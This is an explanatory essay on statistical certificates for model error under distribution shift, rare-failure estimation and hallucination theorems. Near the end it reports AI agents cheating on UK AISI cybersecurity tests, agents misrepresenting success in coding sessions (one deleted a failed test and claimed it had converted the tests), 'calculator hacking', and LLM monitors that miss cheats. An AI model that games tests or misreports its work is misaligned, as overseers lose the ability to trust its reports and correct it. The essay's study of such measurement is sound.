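The Hellinger distance, an f-divergence in its squared form, does admit new inputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no input in common. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used it to bound the error of large image and language classifiers without any information about their internals. For an old error rate e and a Hellinger radius ρ, the new error rate is at most

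e + 2(1 − ρ²)√( ρ²(2 − ρ²) · e(1 − e) ) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

With an old error rate of 1%, a radius of 0.1 allows a new error rate of up to 5.7%, and a radius of 0.3 allows up to 25%. The limit reaches 100% at a radius of about 0.95, and the formula does not apply beyond that.

Suppose a tenth of next month's uploads come from night cameras and the rest stay the same. The Hellinger distance is then 0.23, and the formula raises the 4.2% certificate to 25%. If we assume that the network gets every night photograph wrong, the limit is 13.8%. The Hellinger limit is higher because the ball also contains distributions in which difficult daylight photographs become more common. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is looser than necessary when engineers know what kind of shift to expect.

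One of their experiments used MNIST digits in two colors. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and in the test images the colors were reversed. A classifier trained to separate the two groups relied on color, so it was perfect on the training colors and failed on the reversed ones. The certificate was quite tight on mixtures of the two kinds of image. Because the classifier makes no errors on the training colors, the formula gives a limit equal to the share of digits with reversed colors, which are the ones the classifier gets wrong. If all the digits have reversed colors, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee.

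The researchers knew the distance in this experiment because they had mixed the images themselves. They say that estimating the distance from samples of real data is largely an open problem.

### Moving the inputs

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Making every photograph slightly darker gives a distribution at a small Wasserstein distance from the original, even if the two share no pictures and their KL divergence is infinite.

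To use this distance, engineers need a limit on how fast the loss changes with the input. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, called the Lipschitz constant, then

new risk ≤ old risk + L × radius.

*Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (2025) derives a bound of this type for transformers. But Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues note in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) that L becomes extremely large for deep networks. The error rate has no finite L, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 where the network's answer changes. If every photograph lay close to such a boundary, a tiny shift could raise the error rate from zero to 100%.

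*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the constant L with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the largest possible rise in loss within each distance. This can give a useful limit even for a loss that jumps. Suppose the network's answer for every correctly classified test image stays the same until the image moves by 2 units. An average movement of 0.1 units can then cause new mistakes on at most 0.1/2 = 5% of the images, and Chu's bound gives the same limit of 5 percentage points.

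### The certificate of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a way to train networks against Wasserstein shifts. They give the opponent a price for moving inputs instead of a fixed budget. For each training image z₀, the opponent looks for an altered image z that maximizes

loss(z) − γ × ‖z − z₀‖²,

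where γ is the price per unit of squared distance. Let φ(z₀) be this maximum. During training, the program repeatedly finds the altered image by gradient ascent and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it.

If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression is concave, with a single peak that gradient ascent can find. Finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, so the method uses smooth activations instead.

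The price leads to a bound for any radius. By the definition of φ, the loss on an altered image is at most φ(z₀) plus γ times the squared distance moved. Averaging over the distribution, the worst risk within radius ρ, measured in average squared distance, is at most γρ plus the average of φ. With a training sample in place of the distribution,

worst risk within radius ρ ≤ γρ + average φ on the training images + sampling error.

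With high probability, this bound holds for all weights, radii and penalties at once. Its sampling error term depends on the capacity of the whole class of networks, the same dependence that made the VC bound useless for large networks. Sinha and colleagues left this term out when they plotted their certificates for MNIST, so those curves are not full certificates. They acknowledge that the term may make the bounds too large for practical use where security is critical.

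A test set would remove most of this difficulty. If the network is frozen, the penalty is fixed in advance and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then φ also lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 1.2 points with 10,000 fresh images. The engineers would still have to compute φ correctly for each image. At the penalty used for the MNIST network, the expression maximized to obtain φ was concave for 98% of the training images.

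Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness, and their training took five to ten times as long as usual. Weber and colleagues later compared the two certificates on artificial data and found that the one from Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. The comparison favored the Hellinger certificate, though, because the data came from Gaussian distributions, which always overlap.

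### Adding noise to the inputs

Kumar and colleagues randomize the network's input, which lets them avoid any requirement on the network itself. In one example, their program randomly changes the colors of each picture before classifying it. Two pictures that differ by a small color shift then produce nearly the same distribution of randomized pictures, so any network's accuracy on the two must be similar.

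They measure color shifts on a scale where one unit doubles the intensity of a color channel. If the random changes have a standard deviation of one unit, an average shift of half a unit lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, and an average shift of one unit lowers it by at most 38. The bound depends only on the average shift, so some pictures may shift much more than others.

Another version keeps only one randomly chosen color channel. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy was 87.1% for color shifts of any size, because changing the balance between channels doesn't matter when the network sees only one. This unlimited radius doesn't cover fog or blur, because the distance between two pictures that differ by anything other than a color shift is infinite. Kumar and colleagues say that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated changes such as weather.

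Work on adversarial attacks usually limits how far each input can move, not the average movement. Chu shows that this limit corresponds to a Wasserstein ball defined by the largest movement. The adversarial risk is the worst loss within a distance R of each input, averaged over inputs from the old distribution.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) gives the first nonvacuous PAC-Bayes certificates for this risk. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. A training image counts as correct only if that label is right and common enough to guarantee that every image within distance R gets the same label. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and R = 0.5, for example, the label must come up in at least 84% of the noisy copies. The researchers then apply the Seeger-Maurer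 bound to the share of training images that fail this test.

Like most PAC-Bayes certificates, this one covers a classifier with randomly drawn weights. It also requires the images to come from the old distribution before anyone alters them.

### How the radii compare with real differences

An earlier version of this work, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (2023), plots certificates for R up to about 1.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning two black pixels white moves an MNIST image by 1.41. Inverting the whole image, from a white digit on black to a black digit on white, moves it by about 27, which is about 20 times the largest radius in the plots, yet people can still read the digit easily.

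*Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) measured distances between MNIST and four other collections of small images, using both the images and their labels. MNIST and USPS were not the closest pair, even though both consist of handwritten digits. The distances correlated strongly with how well training on one collection carried over to another. However, they are on a different scale from the certified radii, and the correlation does not give an upper bound on error.

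Distances based on probability ratios are often too large to give a useful bound. In EvalDetectBench, the total variation distance between transcripts of safety tests and transcripts of ordinary use is at least 0.53, which implies a Hellinger distance of at least 0.39. If a model fails in 1% of tests, a ball of that radius allows a failure rate of 37% in ordinary use, though this is again a worst case.

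### Who sets the radius

The guarantee bounds the risk only if the new distribution lies inside the ball. As with the total variation inequality, the old photographs contain no information about how far the distribution will move, so the engineers must get the radius from another source.

Most statistical methods for choosing a radius from a sample make the ball large enough to contain the distribution that produced the sample. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing bounds require this radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Such bounds address overfitting, but the shift caused by a switch to night cameras stays the same size however many daylight photographs engineers collect.

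The radius can be impractical even for that purpose. According to Chu, the necessary Wasserstein radius shrinks like N^(−1/n) for N examples with n dimensions. At that rate, halving the radius for images of 784 pixels would take 2^784 times as many images. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds that the theoretical radii may depend on unknown constants, and that a radius chosen by rule of thumb no longer guarantees that the ball contains the true distribution.

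Using labeled data from the new population, *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a valid radius that shrinks as the calibration sample grows. Such a radius is useful for choosing a decision, but for certifying a fixed model, a random sample of such data would serve better as a test set.

Without such data, someone has to decide which shifts are plausible and how much to sacrifice for protection against them. Li and colleagues' bounds show the tradeoff. For ordinary training, the bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and an example shows that this cannot be improved in general. DRO replaces that distance in the bound with the distance from the ball to the new distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. It works best when people know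 how large the shift will be but not its direction. If they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss and limits how quickly the loss may rise as the distribution moves away from the original.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) warns that training against excessively large changes to the data may harm performance on unaltered data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes designing practically meaningful ambiguity sets as an open challenge.

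Guarding against the wrong distribution shift can also give worse predictions than not guarding against any. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compared prediction methods on data from gene perturbation experiments. Methods that protect against the shifts seen in training did best when the test data shifted in the same directions, but did worse than ordinary least squares when some of the directions were new. The performance of a method designed for unseen directions remained relatively stable.

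Stating a radius at least lets others challenge the assumption. If a developer proposes a KL radius of 0.1 for a model with 1% error, a regulator who considers a radius of 1 plausible can see that the limit on the error rises from 8% to 36%. Applying an ordinary test-set certificate to future inputs implicitly assumes a radius of zero.

### Known groups

The assumption is easiest to defend when the engineers know which groups of inputs may become more common. They can then define the ambiguity set as all mixtures of those groups, without choosing a radius. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on the groups, so it can't exceed the highest group risk.

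For example, the pet website could treat cats by day, dogs by day, cats by night and dogs by night as four groups. With 10,000 fresh photographs from each and δ = 0.05 split equally among the groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points. If the highest measured error in any group is 8%, the bound certifies an error of at most 9.5% on every mixture of the groups, even one that consists entirely of cats at night.

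Group DRO trains a model to minimize the loss on its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that this alone fails for large networks. Such a network can fit all its training data, so its training loss is close to zero in every group, including those where it will do badly on new data. With a stronger penalty on the weights or early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy remained high.

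The 9.5% certificate applies only if new photographs come from the groups in the test set and the distribution within each group stays the same. If the night cameras in the test set were all outdoors, the certificate does not cover pictures taken in a dark kitchen.

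## Why a low average error does not exclude rare catastrophes

If next month's inputs come from exactly the same distribution as the test set, the certificate applies to them. But it bounds only the average error, which can stay low even when a few cases go terribly wrong.

Suppose two programs check prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies, and each makes a mistake on 1% of prescriptions. Program A's mistakes only delay the patient. Most of program B's mistakes do too, but one in 10,000 of its mistakes lets through a fatal dose, or one in every million prescriptions. If every mistake has a loss of 1, both programs have a risk of 1% and will get about the same certificate.

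### Giving disasters a larger loss

The engineers could count a fatal dose as a million delays. Program A's risk is then still 0.01, while program B's is about 1.01, so the new risk does tell them apart. Measuring it is much harder, however. For losses between 0 and M, Hoeffding's margin is M times as wide:

risk ≤ empirical risk + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With a million test prescriptions, M = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1,200. Reducing the margin to 1, the difference between the two programs, would take about 1.5 trillion prescriptions.

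An exact calculation gives a tighter bound, as it does for any rare error. If the million prescriptions include no fatal dose, the calculation limits the rate of fatal doses to three in a million, so they add at most 3 to the risk. Even this limit is too loose to distinguish a risk of 0.01 from one of 1.01. Program B has a 37% chance of producing no fatal dose in a million prescriptions, and its record would then look like program A's.

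### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction β of cases. Over the worst 1% of prescriptions, it is 1 for program A and about 101 for program B. Over the worst millionth, it is 1 for A and a million for B.

CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (1/β) × average of max(loss − t, 0).

Every threshold t gives an upper limit on CVaR, so engineers who choose t before seeing the test data can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average. But the factor 1/β also multiplies the margin of error, raising it from about 1,200 to about 120,000 for the worst 1%. Sharper inequalities reduce this margin, but they cannot make up for disasters that are absent from the test data. If a million test prescriptions include no fatal dose, the worst 1% are 10,000 delays.

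The result also depends on the losses people assign. If a fatal dose counted as only 1,000 delays, program B's CVaR over the worst 1% would be 1.1, nearly the same as A's. With a loss of 1 for every mistake, both programs would have the same CVaR at every level.

### The rule of three

If a program fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

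Establishing a limit of one in a million therefore takes 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and establishing the same limit takes 4.7 million trials. If the engineers then repair the program, they have to start the count again from zero.

At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million still permits a thousand failures a day. Some failures are too severe to accept even once. If a program will be used N times in total, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% requires a failure rate of at most about 0.01/N. Showing this takes about 300N trials without a failure. Trials that influence one another, like those of agents that copy their teammates, provide even less evidence.

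### What reliability engineers concluded

Engineers knew about this limit long before language models existed. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined software for life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, where a typical target is at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

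Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a task difficult, so their programs may fail together. Confirming by experiment that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as before.

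Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if we start with no opinion about a program's failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running another t hours without failing. They also judged evidence from formal proofs and the quality of the development process too weak to support claims of one failure in a billion hours.

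In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

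All three papers conclude that testing alone cannot, in practice, establish such low failure rates before a system goes into use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes both rare-event bounds and evidence from sources other than testing in its overview of reliability methods.

### Searching for catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed learning with catastrophes, a framework for searching for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. An agent acts in a series of episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A transcript is catastrophic only if the observations are plausible and the agent made a terrible decision. During training, a judge can label any transcript, real or invented, as catastrophic or not, so the agent can learn from catastrophes that have never happened.

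Christiano evaluates a learning method by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the agent earns if none occurs. A high reward therefore cannot offset the probability of a catastrophe the way it could in a single average.

With unlimited computing power, the method searches all possible environments before each episode for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, trains the agent on that case, and repeats until it finds no more. Christiano argues that this ends after a limited number of rounds if the agent learns well. But the number of environments grows exponentially, so in practice a second model, the adversary, has to look for likely failures.

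The framework assumes that some way of acting is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. A reader objected that if the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a disaster regardless of the agent's choices. The judge must therefore assess the decision itself, which is difficult if a powerful system's harmful actions look innocent. Christiano answered that people would need help from AI to judge such systems.

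An adversarial search that finds no failures does not certify that there are none. In 2018 Christiano gave the example of failures that become harder to find, with the Nth taking 2^N seconds. A day's search would find 16, and a search a thousand times as long would find only ten more. Widespread use could still reveal others.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this kind of training on a classifier meant to block text describing injuries. People looked for injuries that it missed, some with a software tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. Afterwards, finding a new failure took three times as long without the tool and twice as long with it (26 minutes, up from 13).

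The classifier's performance on ordinary test data did not change, so a certificate computed from those data would not have shown the improvement. But 26 minutes is still a short search, and neither search time measures how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the probability of a harmful answer can be small without being zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several models 313 harmful questions, without tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

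In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that it produces a given harmful behavior. Then they plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, fit a straight line through the ten highest values, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

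Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, one query in 10,000 will have a p of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error over all the sizes they tried was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

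Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that the line continues beyond the data. An unusual type of query absent from the first 900 could make the forecasts wrong.

### Making failures more common

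Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If a case is 1,000 times as probable under the new distribution as under the original, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the new distribution can produce every case in which the model might fail.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a language model's top-ranked output when the input was a random string from a known distribution. The models had one to four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

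Another method estimates the probability without finding any failures. It splits the network's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Running the network on about 65,000 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but the method wrongly assumes that the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling did better on average, but its accuracy was modest. On a scale where a perfect estimate scores 0, its best version scored 1.48 on the four-layer model, compared with 2.16 for the combination method and 2.62 for a constant guess. Importance sampling also fails if the search finds no failing inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if we treat the outputs as random.

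*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that the earlier scores depend on a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. It also finds that the best method depends on which errors are worse. The paper's own method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but Wu and Hilton's combination method could do better when underestimates were much worse, because it tends to overestimate.

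Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and another AI model classifies which answers are harmful, so classification errors affect the estimate.

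Each estimate applies to one wording of a question. When harmful questions were reworded, one new wording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They mainly estimated the probability that a chosen token would appear in a short text, which was as low as one in a billion. With 128 samples from the trained copy, typically 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For GPT-2, estimating probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million took over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including the computation for training.

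The estimate can still be too low without any visible sign. If half of an event's probability comes from texts that the altered copy almost never writes, a typical estimate will be about half the true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out from their samples that they have missed such texts. Their method also needs a signal to guide the copy towards the event, and they had a very informative one because they knew which token to look for.

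### Using patterns in the failures

Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more data than showing that it is low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by finding patterns in models' mistakes on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers varied. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

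Kim and colleagues sampled such cases more often and reweighted the results, which reduced the number of runs they needed by a factor of up to 156. They could tell a model with an error rate of 0.025% from one with an error rate of 0.061%. But they had to see some failures before they could find a pattern, and they left out model-problem combinations that had too few failures.

If failures vary in severity, engineers can also break a rare event into more common steps. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an answer of more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those gets more than 2,000, and so on. Six such steps, each with a probability of one in ten, lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. At each step, the program generates new prompts near the ones that have already passed that step.

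Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needs only the models' answers, so they could include commercial models such as GPT-5.4, and as few as 200 evaluations were enough. However, they generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and they stress that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate failure rates in real use.

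Unlike the length of an answer, many disasters don't vary by degree. An agent either deletes a company's database or doesn't, and the runs in which it doesn't may contain no sign of how close it came.

### When an average is enough

These limits matter much less when people can tolerate and count individual failures. If the pet website receives 10,000 uploads a day, a certificate of 4.2% means that wrong labels should average at most about 420 a day. The owners can compare the cost of correcting them with the cost of a better network. The pharmacy could plan for delays in the same way, but not for fatal doses.

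OpenAI researchers show how useful such averages can be in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer with one from an unreleased model, and had another model check the new answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, the rates predicted this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use.

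The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behavior they call calculator hacking. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but found it in 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and real use, so a larger sample would not have fixed it. The researchers could find the mistake and look for its cause because OpenAI could count the behavior after release.

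They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, roughly the lowest rate they could detect. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes 100,000 conversations without the behavior, which is feasible for a large company. At a billion conversations a day, a behavior just below that threshold would still occur about 30,000 times daily. The company can measure this rate and reduce it in the next version if each case is a minor deception that someone can correct, but if a single case could cause irreversible harm, that harm could occur on the first day of use, before the company can fix the behavior.

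## The certified loss and the property people care about

OpenAI's researchers could forecast a model's misbehavior before release because another model had checked each simulated answer for it. Every generalization bound also depends on scoring each example, and it limits only the average of that score. The score can come from any fixed rule that takes the model and an example and returns a number within a known range. Lotfi and colleagues note, for instance, that their token-level theorem covers any bounded risk.

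People usually care about a property other than the certified loss, such as whether a model's answers are true. When a program can score that property on every example, the bound applies to it. If only a fallible judge can score it, the bound covers agreement with the judge. If the property concerns why a model acts as it does, scoring its outputs can't establish whether the model has it.

### Scoring the property itself

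A checker can confirm that each output of a list-sorting program contains the same items as the input in the right order, which is exactly what the program's users want. If the program sorts 10,000 random lists without a mistake, its failure rate on such lists is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

Even when exam questions have known answers, someone has to decide how to score "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

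Suppose model A answers 60% of the questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. Model B gives the same correct answers but guesses on the rest and gets a tenth of those right. B's accuracy is 64%, so it ranks above A. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises its expected score only if its confidence is above t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and A averages 0.60 points per question while B averages −2.60.

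With 10,000 questions, Hoeffding's margin is 0.012 for accuracy and 0.12 for the penalized score, whose range is ten times as wide. Engineers could easily certify the ranking under either score, but the theorem doesn't help them choose which score to use.

### Scoring through a judge

Suppose up to 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and a certificate limits a network's disagreement with the labels to 2%. When the network is wrong on an input, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too, so its true error is at most 2% + 3% = 5%. If exactly 3% of the labels are wrong, the true error is also at least 1%, because the network must agree with some of the wrong labels. A network that agreed with every label would then have a true error of 3%.

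A larger test set can reduce the sampling margin in the 2%, but it doesn't reduce the 3%. The engineers also need evidence for the 3%. If experts recheck 1,000 random labels and find 20 wrong, an exact binomial calculation limits the share of wrong labels to about 2.9%, at 95% confidence. The two limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. The experts could also check the network's own answers on those 1,000 inputs. If they found 20 mistakes, they could certify a true error of 2.9% instead of 5%. Auditing the labels is still worthwhile because people can reuse the audit for every network they later test on those labels.

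This calculation assumes that the labels exist before the network answers. A judge who reads the model's answer and then approves or rejects it has no fixed error rate. Suppose a judge mistakenly approves 3% of an old model's answers, and developers train a new model to get the judge's approval. Training rewards the wrong answers that this judge tends to accept, so the rate of mistaken approvals may be much higher for the new model. Someone would have to measure it again on the new model's answers.

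Language models often serve as judges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one to monitor whether agents broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. AISI tested the monitor on cheats that people had identified by hand, but warns that it may still miss some, so the reported rates are lower-bound estimates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs. If the monitor missed a fifth of all cheats and raised no false alarms, the true rate in those runs would be 17.6%. More runs would narrow the margin of error around 14.1% but would not reveal the gap between the measured and true rates.

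An agent's own report is less reliable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

### What next-token loss leaves out

The compression bounds for language models certify how well a model predicts text, and text is an unreliable guide to what is true. If people often write that humans use only a tenth of their brains, a model lowers its loss by assigning high probability to the usual ending of that sentence, even though the claim is false.

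The loss also gives little weight to most individual facts. Suppose one token in 10,000 states an obscure person's birthday. A model that doesn't know these birthdays and gives each date a probability of 1/365 loses about 8.5 bits on each such token, which is less than 0.001 bits per token when averaged over all the text. LLaMA2-7B's certificate is 4.28 bits per token, so it gives practically no evidence of whether the model knows birthdays or makes them up.

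Meta tuned LLaMA2's chat versions to be more useful and safer in conversation, but their bounds are looser, which shows how far the certified loss can differ from what users want. The table gives Lotfi and colleagues' results for the two-bit models.

| Size | Top-1 error, base | Top-1 error, chat | Bits per token, base | Bits per token, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.55% | 49.10% | 4.28 | 4.54 |
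| 13B | 47.85% | 49.82% | 4.52 | 4.77 |
| 70B | 56.24% | 58.26% | 6.14 | 6.40 |

(The paper's shorter table lists 58.26% for the base 70B model, which its full results give as the chat model's figure.)

The chat versions also have looser bounds than their base models at three and four bits per weight. A chat model has as many weights as its base model, so the penalty for file length is about the same. Most of the difference must come from the loss on the Amber text, which consists largely of web pages, papers and code. Someone who chose an assistant by its bound would choose the base model every time, even though it was not trained as an assistant.

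### Why a well-fitted model states falsehoods

For some facts, fitting the training text well even implies making false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing text generation with a classification problem. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. A classifier then has to recognize valid texts in a mixture that is half training text and half errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as this classifier, by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their result is

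rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − c.

Here c measures miscalibration, the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

In the proof, twice the classification error equals the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of possible errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of E. If 30% of the training text lies below the threshold and c is zero, 30% of the model's output lies below it too. Valid texts there have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

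A model that has to state one person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the mixture. With c = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

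Pretraining tends to make c small. If developers multiplied the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor and then rescaled all probabilities to sum to 1, the loss would initially change at a rate of exactly c. So if c is not zero, a small adjustment lowers the loss, and training should make it. A model that always said "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays would make fewer false statements but predict the training text worse.

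A second theorem estimates how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern people who appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample made up of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next draw will be something new.

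The rigorous limit is weaker because, for N training examples, it subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the 20%, as well as c. If c = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million.

### What the theorem assumes

The assumption of error-free training data is unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues argue that real errors in the data would only raise the error rate. The calibration assumption matters more, because it fits models fresh from pretraining but later training can change their calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate, since a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. They think models still produce falsehoods after later training largely because benchmarks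 reward guessing.

The birthday result also applies only to facts that nobody could infer from the rest of the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on arithmetic or on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as the titles of publications. Invented references therefore need another explanation. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also stresses that the result is restricted to arbitrary facts, and adds that its own results use different definitions of calibration and error, so they cannot be equated with the earlier ones.

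Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the earlier version more closely. That version counts a statement as true if the source of the training text can produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. One form of the bound also weakens as the training set grows, and becomes vacuous once the number of training statements exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of true ones.

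Das and Srivastava prove that neither more data nor giving up calibration is enough to solve the problem within this framework. A model that often produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. But they keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the result does not apply to arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has not seen.

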